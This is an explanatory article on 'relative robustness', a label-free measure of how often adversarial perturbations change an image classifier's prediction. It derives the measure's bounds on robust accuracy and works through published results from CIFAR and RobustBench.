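# Relative robustness: measuring adversarial vulnerability without labels

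## What relative robustness measures and when it is needed

Relative robustness is a score for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. It is the share of inputs for which no small change, within a stated limit, makes the classifier switch from its original answer. Computing it requires the classifier, a collection of inputs and a way to search for changes that cause a switch, but not the correct answers. Most robustness scores compare the classifier's output with labels supplied by people, so they can't be computed for the large amount of data that nobody has labeled.

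An attacker chooses these changes, called adversarial perturbations, to make the classifier fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda", then gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the effect widely known in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such a perturbation for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Random noise does far less damage. In their pictures of handwritten digits, about half were still classified correctly under noise that made them hardly readable, but none were under adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large.

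### A four-pixel example

A grey image of two rows of two pixels is small enough to work through by hand, unlike a photograph. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the task is to say which column has the higher total brightness. Suppose training went badly and produced a classifier that compares only the two pixels in the top row.

An attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files usually use for brightness. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The attacker can lower one top pixel and raise the other, changing the difference between them by at most about 0.063. The clean prediction in the table is the class the classifier gives the unaltered image.

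| Image | Top row | Bottom row | True answer | Clean prediction | Can the attacker change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | left | left | no |
| Fragile | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | left | left | yes |
| Misread | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.10 | left | right | no |

On the fragile image, the attacker darkens the top-left pixel to 0.489 and brightens the top-right pixel to 0.531. The output flips to "right", although the left column is still more than twice as bright as the right.

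Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, which is two in three here. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every perturbation within the budget. Only the clear image passes, so robust accuracy is one in three. Relative robustness doesn't use the true-answer column. It counts an image if no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's clean prediction. This holds for both the clear image and the misread image, so relative robustness is two in three.

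The two scores differ on the misread image. The classifier's prediction for it is wrong, and no permitted perturbation changes that prediction. Such a stably wrong input counts fully toward relative robustness, so the gap between the two scores depends on how many of these inputs the data contain.

In symbols, write $h(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to input $x$, $c(x)$ for the correct class, and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ for everything the attacker can reach from $x$ within budget $\varepsilon$, with $x$ itself included. For an $x$ drawn at random from the data, clean accuracy $A$, robust accuracy $R$ and relative robustness $S$ are

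$$A=\Pr\big[h(x)=c(x)\big]$$

$$R=\Pr\big[h(x')=c(x)\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\big]$$

$$S=\Pr\big[h(x')=h(x)\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)\big]$$

Unlike the formulas for $A$ and $R$, the formula for $S$ does not include the correct class $c$. The stability risk is $1 - S$.

### Data that nobody has labelled

Measuring robust accuracy requires a labeled test set. The well-known benchmarks include labels, but they are often unavailable for the data a model receives once deployed. Suppose a city buys a vehicle classifier trained on labeled daytime images and uses it with new cameras that have different lenses and worse light. The cameras produce thousands of images, and nobody has labeled them.

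Bianchettin, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026), in *Learning Robustness at Test-Time from a Non-Robust Teacher*, start from much the same position: a pretrained model in a new environment, a small set of unlabelled images from that environment, and no access to the original training data. They write the standard adversarial error, which is one minus robust accuracy, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbb{1}\big(f(\hat{x})\neq y\big)\Big]$$

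Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds. The expression is the share of inputs for which $f$ gives an answer other than $y$ on some permitted $\hat{x}$, so computing it requires labels.

Somebody has to measure the model's robustness again on images from the city's new cameras, because the figure from the maker's own test set may not hold there. Bianchettin and colleagues point to earlier findings that even mild shifts in the data can cut a pretrained model's adversarial robustness substantially while its clean performance stays fairly stable. If that happens with the new cameras, the old figure is wrong, and a spot check of ordinary accuracy will not reveal the problem.

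*Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust* (2024) treats missing labels as normal for most people who run machine learning models. In the setting it describes, they have a live stream of unlabeled data and can query the model but not see inside it. Outlier detection and tests for distribution shift give them hints about robustness but don't measure it. The paper proposes tracking the numerical stability of the model's outputs, which is a finer measure than a count of class changes but harder to interpret as a share of inputs at risk.

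In the standard test, an attack tries to move the classifier away from a reference label, which is the true label. Relative robustness uses the classifier's own clean prediction as the reference instead and keeps the rest of the test the same. Bianchettin and colleagues make a similar change in training, where the clean predictions of a second model, the "teacher", serve as the reference for the model under attack. They also note that without labels, a robustness term alone is generally too weak to guide training. The same caution applies to measurement, because a classifier can easily keep its predictions stable if they don't have to be correct.

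### Three definitions of a successful attack

Researchers have used several definitions of a successful attack, often without saying which. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts them by what the prediction $h(x')$ on the perturbed input is compared with: the prediction on the original input, the correct class of the original input, or the correct class of the perturbed input.

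| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Risk at budget $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $h(x')\neq h(x)$ | $\Pr[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq h(x)]$ |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | $\Pr[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq c(x)]$ |
| Error region | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | $\Pr[\exists x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): h(x')\neq c(x')]$ |

Relative robustness is one minus the prediction-change risk. Standard robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, so named because the classifier has to recover the original input's correct answer from a corrupted copy. Under the error-region definition, an attack has to push the input into the error region, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong.

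With a budget of zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the classifier's ordinary error rate, but the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier because the input has not changed. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a trivial network which always gives the same incorrect answer satisfies a prediction-change criterion. Its relative robustness would be 100% at any budget.

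Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition as the default because it alone guarantees that the perturbed input is misclassified. That is the right goal, but Wang and colleagues observe that it can seldom be measured, because nobody has labels for the perturbed points. They use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Someone with no labels at all, even for the original inputs, has to measure prediction change.

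The three definitions agree under two assumptions, initial correctness and truth proximity. Initial correctness means that the classifier is right about the original input, $h(x)=c(x)$. This makes the prediction-change condition, $h(x')\neq h(x)$, equivalent to the corrupted-instance condition, $h(x')\neq c(x)$. Truth proximity means that no perturbation within the budget alters the correct answer, $c(x')=c(x)$, which makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions equivalent. Reading robust accuracy as a rate of real mistakes already requires truth proximity, so replacing robust accuracy with relative robustness adds only the assumption of initial correctness.

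Initial correctness fails for the misread image above because the classifier outputs "right" when the truth is "left". No attacker can change that output, so the attack fails under the prediction-change definition. It succeeds under the other two definitions before the attacker has done anything.

Truth proximity fails for an image with pixel values 0.52 and 0.50 in the top row and 0.50 twice in the bottom row. A perfect classifier that adds up both columns reports the left one as brighter, 1.02 to 1.00. The attacker then darkens the top-left pixel and brightens the top-right one by the full budget, which makes the totals about 0.99 and 1.03. The right column is now brighter, and the classifier correctly reports it. Prediction change and corrupted instance both count this as a successful attack, although the classifier was right both times.

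The same failure can also flatter a bad classifier. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs that are strings of random bits. The correct answer is "yes" when every bit in a certain set $c$ equals 1, and the classifier has learned a rule of the same form with a different set $h$. They prove that the average number of bit flips needed to change the prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}|h|+2^{-|h|}$$

while the average number needed to produce an actual error is at most $1+\min\{|h|,|c|\}$, where $|h|$ and $|c|$ are the sizes of the two sets. Put in 20 bits for the learned rule and 2 for the true one. Changing the prediction takes about ten flips on average, and producing an error takes at most three: the attacker sets the two bits that matter to 1, the correct answer becomes "yes", and the classifier goes on answering "no". The corrupted-instance definition misses this as well, so labels on the original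 inputs would not have helped.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) say in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the definitions coincide in various natural settings such as image classification. That seems fair for truth proximity at a budget like 8/255, where a person would usually see no difference between the original and perturbed pictures. But it is too generous for initial correctness, because the error rate of the clean predictions is unknown on a new, unlabelled domain.

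### The count in the early papers

The habit of comparing a network with itself is as old as the term "adversarial example", which Szegedy and colleagues coined. Their search took an image $x$ and a class $l$ other than the network's own answer $f(x)$, and solved

$$\text{minimise}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where $r$ is the perturbation and $m$ the number of pixel values. The true class appears nowhere in the problem. The prose of the paper is less consistent. In one place the aim is to change the network's prediction, and in another it is to perturb a correctly classified image until the network gets it wrong. For their examples the distinction hardly mattered, because they began with images that the network had right. A well-known set of pictures shows correctly recognised images which the network AlexNet labels "ostrich" after an almost invisible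 change. They also stated truth proximity outright, as the expectation that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change the underlying class.

Two years later the comparison became an explicit definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier $\hat{k}$ at an image $x$ as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its estimated label:

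$$\Delta(x;\hat{k})=\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat{k}(x+r)\neq\hat{k}(x)$$

Their opening illustration shows an image that the network classifies as a whale before the perturbation and as a turtle after it. To score a whole network, they divided each perturbation's length by the length of the image vector and averaged the results over the test set. One of the networks, CaffeNet, misclassified 42.6% of its test images. For those images, the recorded distance was from a wrong answer to some other answer, possibly the right one.

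In the same year, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) brought label-free attacks into training in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They chose the harmful direction from the model's own output distribution, so that they could also train on unlabelled examples.

DeepFool's measure is an average distance, whereas relative robustness is a share of inputs at a fixed budget. The step from one to the other came with Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They called a classifier $f$ robust at a point $x_*$ if $f(x)=f(x_*)$ for every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, with distance taken as the largest change to any single pixel. The smallest $\varepsilon$ at which this fails is the pointwise robustness $\rho(f,x_*)$, and the "adversarial frequency" is

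$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\rho(f,x_*)\leq\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the stability risk, so $S=1-\phi$, except for inputs whose nearest change of prediction lies exactly at the limit. Bastani and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, two and a half times the 8/255 of the example above. They paired the frequency with a "severity", the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among the inputs that fail, and judged that frequency is usually more important. Eight years later, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still listed both as measures of global robustness and also ranked frequency above severity.

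In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) reported a "fooling ratio", which is a looser version of the count. They added a single perturbation to all 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet challenge and measured the proportion whose predicted label changed. The proportion was 93.7% for the network VGG-F, with no pixel value changed by more than 10. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image does at least as well, so this result shows, without using any correct labels, that the relative robustness of VGG-F at that perturbation size is at most 6.3%.

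### A name with other meanings

The quantity is well established under the names adversarial frequency and prediction-change risk, and the fooling ratio is close to it. "Relative robustness" is not a standard name. Here "relative" means relative to the model's own prediction on the clean input, but a reader who knows the robustness literature may well take it to mean something else.

The likeliest confusion is with a ratio of accuracies. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, divide a network's accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones,

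$$\frac{A_\phi}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $\phi$ now stands for the type of perturbation, either an attack or an ordinary corruption such as blur. They call the result simply a "robustness score". It needs labels twice, once above the line and once below. It also gives a different number. On the three images in the first table, robust accuracy is one in three and clean accuracy two in three, so the ratio is one half, while relative robustness is two thirds.

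Both scores can make a useless model look good, though not always the same models. Laugros and colleagues warn that a network with random outputs would have a ratio of 1, since perturbation cannot make it less accurate, and they compare ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy. If the network draws a new random output for every query, relative robustness would reveal the problem, because the predictions keep changing. A network that always predicts the same class gets a perfect score on both.

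Other papers use "relative robustness" for scores based on accuracy. In *LR0.FM* (2025), a benchmark of how well image models perform on low-resolution pictures, some models whose predictions are almost random have a relative robustness of roughly 20 to 40%. The benchmark therefore includes an improved version of the score that falls towards zero as a model's full-resolution accuracy approaches chance. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) reports both "absolute" and "relative" robustness scores for models that recognise actions in video. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes "relative" from "effective" robustness when comparing ways to make models handle naturally different data, and finds that adversarially robust models can have effective robustness without relative robustness.

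Anyone who publishes the label-free score should print its definition and the perturbation budget beside the name. "Prediction-change risk at 8/255" is clumsier than "relative robustness" but much harder to misread.

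## What the score implies about robust accuracy

Relative robustness equals robust accuracy plus the share of stably wrong inputs, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy without labels. A lower bound also requires the clean accuracy, and that bound can be far below the upper one if the classifier is often wrong.

### Four groups of inputs

Inputs fall into four groups, depending on whether the clean prediction is right and whether an attacker with a given budget can change it. In the table, $W$ is the share of inputs that are stably wrong, meaning the prediction is wrong and the attacker cannot change it, and $V$ is the share whose wrong prediction the attacker can change.

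| Clean prediction | Attacker cannot change it | Attacker can change it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | stably right: $R$ | fragile right: $A-R$ | $A$ |
| Wrong | stably wrong: $W$ | fragile wrong: $V$ | $1-A$ |
| Total | $S$ | $1-S$ | $1$ |

The stably right group is the same thing as robust accuracy. The set $B_\varepsilon(x)$ contains the unaltered input, so a classifier that is right everywhere in the set is right on the clean input and never changes its answer. Conversely, a right answer that never changes is right everywhere in the set. Adding up the "cannot change" column gives

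$$S=R+W$$

and since $W$ cannot be negative, $S\geq R$.

The clear, fragile and misread images from the four-pixel example fill three of the cells. An image with 0.50 and 0.52 in the top row and 0.90 and 0.10 in the bottom row fills the fragile wrong cell. Its left column is brighter, 1.40 to 0.62, but the classifier uses only the top row and outputs "right". An attacker who brightens the top-left pixel to 0.531 and darkens the top-right one to 0.489 changes the output to the correct answer, "left". Over these four images, clean accuracy is one half, robust accuracy is one quarter and relative robustness is one half.

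Robust accuracy can't exceed relative robustness at the same budget, so a low score shows that robust accuracy is low, even without labels. For example, the network VGG-F had a relative robustness of at most 6.3%, so its robust accuracy at that budget is also at most 6.3%. A high score is much less informative, because if the clean accuracy is unknown, a score of 90% is compatible with any robust accuracy from 0 to 90%.

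The inequality also matters for reading published results, because some papers report $S$ under a name that suggests $R$. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), "robust accuracy" is the share of test inputs on which the attack finds no permitted perturbation that changes the prediction. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of samples on which no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Neither definition requires the prediction to be correct. A reader who takes such a figure for standard robust accuracy overestimates it by $W$, which is small for an accurate classifier but may be large for an inaccurate one.

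### Why measured scores keep the same order

$R$ and $S$ are defined over every perturbation within the budget, but an attack tries only some of them and may miss one that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, and the same is true of measured relative robustness. The two measured values fall in the same order as the true values if both tests use the same attack, with the same settings and the same random starting point for each image. Otherwise, the order may differ.

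Every image that counts toward measured robust accuracy, $R$, also counts toward measured relative robustness, $S$. If the clean prediction is right, it matches the true label, so both tests use the same reference label. They therefore run the same computation and either both find a change or both miss it. If the clean prediction is wrong, the image already counts as a failure for robust accuracy and can only add to relative robustness.

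The score can fall below robust accuracy when the two are measured with different attacks. The documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack, reports one model's robust accuracy on 50 images under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the model's loss while staying within the perturbation budget, leaves a robust accuracy of 58%, or 29 images. The first attack in a shortened version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, leaves 54%, or 27 images. The model gets four of the 50 images wrong before any attack. Suppose the stronger attack is used to measure relative robustness, and the model's prediction stays the same on one of those four. The score is then 28 images, or 56%, which is below the 58% robust accuracy measured with PGD.

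Using the same random seed may not be enough to guarantee the order. In the RobustBench example, AutoAttack skips the four misclassified images and attacks the other 46, whereas a test of relative robustness has to attack all 50. If the program draws starting points in sequence, every image after the first skipped one gets a different start in the two tests. The order is guaranteed if both scores come from a single run that attacks every image against its clean prediction, with the labels used afterward to count how many of the stable images are classified correctly.

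The budget also has to match (RobustBench flags several entries that use 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is about 0.0314), as does the rule that an input misclassified before the attack counts as a failure. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, studies a different case, in which each input undergoes one given perturbation, such as noise, and only the prediction after it counts. A wrong prediction can then become right. For example, a classifier might get two of four inputs right, with the inputs split evenly between two classes. If noise leaves the two right predictions unchanged and corrects the two wrong ones, accuracy under noise is 100%, but only half the predictions stayed the same.

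For data and models in which all classes are equally common, Liu's formula for accuracy under perturbation can be rearranged as $AA^*+(1-A)(1-A^*)$, where $A^*$ is the share of unchanged predictions. For the four inputs, it gives one half, although the real figure is 100%. The formula also assumes that right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change, and there is no reason to expect that when an attacker picks perturbations to do harm. A testing script that perturbs every image and then computes accuracy has the same problem as the four-input example, because it may give the model credit for errors that the perturbation happened to correct.

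### The range for robust accuracy

Suppose someone knows both $A$ and $S$. The four groups add up to 1, so $W=1-A-V$. Putting this into $S=R+W$ gives

$$R=A+S-1+V$$

The share $V$ of fragile wrong inputs is unknown but cannot be negative, which makes $A+S-1$ a floor for $R$. Robust accuracy cannot exceed $A$ or $S$ either, because the stably right inputs are part of both. Together,

$$\max(0,\,A+S-1)\ \leq\ R\ \leq\ \min(A,\,S)$$

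Each of the four limits is attainable. The table shows how 100 images could fall into the groups.

| Group | $A=80\%$, $S=70\%$: lowest $R$ | $A=80\%$, $S=70\%$: highest $R$ | $A=40\%$, $S=50\%$: lowest $R$ | $A=40\%$, $S=50\%$: highest $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably right ($R$) | 50 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| Fragile right | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Stably wrong | 20 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Fragile wrong | 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

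If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and 70% relative robustness on 100 images, its robust accuracy is lowest, at 50%, when all 20 errors are stable, and highest, at 70%, when none are. If clean accuracy is 40% and relative robustness is 50%, $A+S-1$ is negative, so robust accuracy could be zero, meaning that an attacker could make the classifier wrong on every image.

The range is never wider than the error rate $1-A$, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a robust accuracy within five points of its relative robustness under any attack. The range shrinks to a single value when $S$ is 100%. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer on ten equally common classes has $A=10\%$ and $S=100\%$, and both limits equal its robust accuracy of 10%.

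Clean accuracy and relative robustness must be measured on the same data, so the city in the earlier example can't combine the maker's clean accuracy on daytime images with relative robustness on its own night-time ones. A measured $S$ may also be too high, because an attack can miss perturbations that change the prediction. The ceiling on true robust accuracy still holds in that case, but the floor may be too high. A safe floor needs certificates, which are proofs that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Proven and measured robust accuracy can be close. One model on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%.

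The floor goes back at least to Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They started from the observation that if $f(x')$ is wrong, then either $f(x)$ was wrong already or the perturbation changed the prediction:

$$\mathbb{1}\big(f(x')\neq y\big)\leq\mathbb{1}\big(f(x)\neq y\big)+\mathbb{1}\big(f(x')\neq f(x)\big)$$

Taking the worst permitted $x'$ for each input and averaging over the data gives $1-R\leq(1-A)+(1-S)$, which rearranges to the lower bound $R\geq A+S-1$. The right-hand side of the first inequality counts fragile wrong inputs twice, once as errors and once as changes, so it exceeds $1-R$ by exactly $V$.

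Their Theorem 1 adds what can be learned from a finite labelled sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ labelled examples, every classifier $f$ in the family $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

$$1-R\ \leq\ (1-S)+\hat{E}(f)+\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{E}(f)$ is the error rate on the labelled sample, and $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{F})$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well classifiers in the family can fit random labels. Labels are needed only to measure ordinary accuracy, since the term $1-S$ can be estimated from unlabelled data. The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. With 10,000 labelled examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term alone adds 4.1 percentage points, and because large networks can memorise random labels, their Rademacher term is so large that the bound is useless. The Rademacher term is included because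 training may have used the same labelled examples to pick $f$, so it isn't needed when a finished classifier is tested on fresh images.

The theorem was more useful as a guide to training. Zhai and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and then again with the remaining 40,000 training images added without labels. On the unlabelled images, they attacked the network's own predictions. Robust accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack rose from 37.48% to 42.48%, although clean accuracy fell from 73.79% to 73.35%. The whole gain came from correct predictions becoming more stable, with the share that survived the attack rising from 50.79% to 57.91%.

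### Perturbations that correct an error

The remaining uncertainty is about the wrong predictions, and one way to learn about them is to try to correct them. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) calls an input a hypocritical example if the classifier gets it wrong but a small perturbation makes the answer right. The fragile wrong image above becomes one when the attacker changes its top row. The "false friend" secretly perturbs the test images so that a bad model passes inspection. This is easy with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, such perturbations raised the accuracy of a normally trained network from 94.4% to 100%, and that of a network trained with 90% noisy labels from 9.8% to 100%. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) later considered the same kind of perturbation in training data, where it can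 make a standard defence ineffective.

For relative robustness, the useful part of the work is a pair of theorems that split each kind of risk between right and wrong predictions. Let $r$ be the share of right predictions that an attacker can change, $u$ the share of wrong predictions that an attacker can change, and $q$ the share of wrong predictions that a helpful perturbation can correct. Theorem 4.3 is

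$$1-R=(1-A)+A\,r$$

The formula separates the errors a classifier makes without an attack from those the attacker adds. It can be rearranged as $R=A(1-r)$, a product that researchers still use. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports robustness on correctly classified inputs and multiplies it by clean accuracy to get robust accuracy over all inputs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) measures an attack's success rate only on initially correct inputs, and adversarial accuracy on all inputs. One minus that success rate is $R/A$, which is neither robust accuracy nor relative robustness.

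Theorem 4.5 does the same for the stability risk:

$$1-S=A\,r+(1-A)\,u,\qquad u\geq q$$

The term $A\,r$ appears in both theorems, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

$$S-R=(1-A)(1-u)=W$$

This is the identity from the four-group table, with the stably wrong share written as the error rate times the share of errors that an adversary cannot change. Theorem 4.5 therefore includes the behaviour of wrong predictions, which Theorem 4.3 omits. Zhai and colleagues' inequality doesn't require studying the wrong predictions separately, but it gives only a lower bound. Tao and colleagues concluded that training to minimise only the standard adversarial risk may leave wrong predictions easy to "correct", whereas minimising the stability risk should make them harder to change.

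The experiments measured $q$ but not $u$, so the published figures give only bounds on $S$. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat". No permitted perturbation changes the answer to "dog", but one changes it to "deer". A helpful attack fails on this photograph, but the prediction is still unstable, so the photograph counts toward $u$ and not $q$. With only two classes, the only way to change a wrong answer is to make it right, so $u=q$.

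Proofs have the same gap. Tao and colleagues also tested a type of network in which changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each class score by at most $\varepsilon$. If the predicted class leads the true class by at least $2\varepsilon$, no permitted perturbation can make the true class win outright. This let them guarantee that nearly half of the network's errors could not be turned into correct predictions. To prove that a wrong prediction is stable, however, they would have to show that the predicted class leads every other class by that much, not just the true class.

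Write $F$ for accuracy under helpful perturbations, the share of inputs that are right already or that a helpful perturbation can correct. Then $F=A+(1-A)q$, so $1-F$ is the share of inputs that are wrong and impossible to correct. Every stably wrong input is among them, which gives

$$R\ \leq\ S\ \leq\ R+(1-F)$$

The lower end applies if all the uncorrectable errors can move to another wrong class, and the upper end if none can.

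### Bounds from a published experiment

Tao and colleagues published $A$, $R$ and $F$ for several networks at a budget of 8/255, which is enough to work out a range for $S$. These are historical figures for a small network, ResNet-18, from a 2020 preprint published at the AAAI conference in 2022. The networks below were trained on clean, correctly labelled images with TRADES, a method that penalises both ordinary errors and unstable predictions. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. All numbers are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

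| Quantity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, $A$ | 81.05 | 57.27 | 47.86 |
| Robust accuracy, $R$ | 53.32 | 30.00 | 22.03 |
| Accuracy under helpful perturbations, $F$ | 95.17 | 82.88 | 75.04 |
| All errors, $1-A$ | 18.95 | 42.73 | 52.14 |
| Errors a helpful perturbation corrects, $F-A$ | 14.12 | 25.61 | 27.18 |
| Errors it does not correct, $1-F$ | 4.83 | 17.12 | 24.96 |
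| Range for $S$ | 53.32 to 58.15 | 30.00 to 47.12 | 22.03 to 46.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the network misclassifies 18.95% of the clean images. Helpful perturbations correct 14.12 points of that, so those images are unstable and cannot count toward $S$. The other 4.83 points may be stable or may move to another wrong class. Robust accuracy is 53.32%, so $S$ lies between 53.32% and 58.15%, depending on how many of those remaining images are stable. On CIFAR-100, 17.12 points are undecided, and $S$ lies between 30.00% and 47.12%.

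The possible gap between $S$ and $R$ is about three and a half times as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, for two reasons. There are 2.3 times as many errors, and each is an input that might be stably wrong. The helpful attack also fails to correct a larger share of them, 40% compared with 25%.

The same pattern appears on a single dataset when only the training changes. TRADES has a setting for how much weight to give stability. With a weight of 1, the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 88.13%, a robust accuracy of 48.26% and an accuracy of 98.88% under helpful perturbations, so $S$ was between 48.26% and 49.38%. With a weight of 100, robust accuracy was almost the same at 47.78%, but clean accuracy fell to 65.82% and accuracy under helpful perturbations to 79.30%, so $S$ was between 47.78% and 68.48%. Relative robustness could therefore rank the second network higher, even though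 its robust accuracy is slightly lower.

A normally trained network has no such gap. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 0.00% and its accuracy under helpful perturbations was 100.00%, so its relative robustness must also be zero. An attacker could change nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones.

The published figures are not enough to determine where in its range each $S$ lies. Tao and colleagues also tried to push misclassified images toward one fixed class at a time, and found that the true class was much easier to reach than a typical other class, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that many unstable errors are correctable. But an attacker who only wants to change the prediction can pick whichever other class is easiest for each image, and we can't infer how often that works from the success rates for single classes.

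The attacks used 20 PGD steps, and a better search would have changed some of these numbers. The top of each range still holds for the true $S$, because a stronger harmful attack can only lower $R$ and a stronger helpful one can only raise $F$. For example, 100 steps of another attack, C&W, raised $F$ for the CIFAR-10 network from 95.17% to 96.08%, which lowers the top of the range to 57.24%. The bottom is less certain, since a stronger harmful attack might lower the true $S$ below 53.32%.

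### Newer models

Robust classifiers have become much more accurate since then, so the largest possible gap has shrunk. The current leader on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. RobustBench doesn't list accuracy under helpful perturbations, but the gap cannot exceed the clean error rate of 6.32%, so $S$ must be between 73.71% and 80.03%. The same crude method gives a maximum gap of 18.95 points for the TRADES network. The CIFAR-100 leader has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, so its gap could still be as large as 24.78 points.

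These robust accuracies are upper bounds too. One CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it in first place, but a stronger attack brought it down to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figures and so calls this model the most robust on the list.

Bunzel surveyed 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024, and found much slower progress on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the 98 CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% clean accuracy, so their relative robustness exceeds their robust accuracy by at most 12.51 points on average. The 38 CIFAR-100 models average 66.61% clean accuracy and 32.12% robust accuracy, so their average relative robustness could be as high as 65.51%, about twice their average robust accuracy.

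## Deciding what counts as a changed prediction

Relative robustness depends on which inputs are counted and what counts as a changed prediction. If a model doesn't choose a class from a fixed list, the tester also needs a rule for comparing outputs. Testers should make these choices before running an attack, because anyone who sees the results first can pick rules that make the model look more robust.

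### Which inputs to count

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on 1,000 labeled inputs, trying to change each clean prediction. The numbers below are invented. An input is "confident" if the classifier gives its top class a probability of at least 0.9 before the attack.

| Clean prediction | Result of the attack | All inputs | Confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | unchanged | 560 | 470 |
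| Right | changed | 240 | 60 |
| Wrong | unchanged | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | changed | 120 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 600 |

This one attack supports at least four different headline figures.

| Name | Calculation | Result | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (240 + 120) / 1,000 | 36% | no |
| Attack success rate | 240 / 800 | 30% | yes |
| Robust error | (240 + 80 + 120) / 1,000 | 44% | yes |
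| Fooling rate, confident inputs only | (60 + 30) / 600 | 15% | no |

Relative robustness is one minus the fooling rate, or 64%. The fooling rate leaves out the 80 inputs whose predictions were wrong and didn't change, but includes 120 inputs that were already wrong before the attack, some of which the attack may have corrected. Robust error counts all 200 wrong predictions as failures, so it mixes ordinary mistakes with errors caused by the attack.

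The attack success rate covers only the 800 inputs that the classifier gets right, so it can favor an inaccurate model. Suppose a second classifier gets only 600 inputs right, and the attack changes 150 of its right predictions and 240 of its wrong ones. Its attack success rate is 25%, which looks better than the first classifier's 30%, but its fooling rate is 39% and its robust error is 55%. The two success rates are also measured on different inputs, since each classifier gets different ones right.

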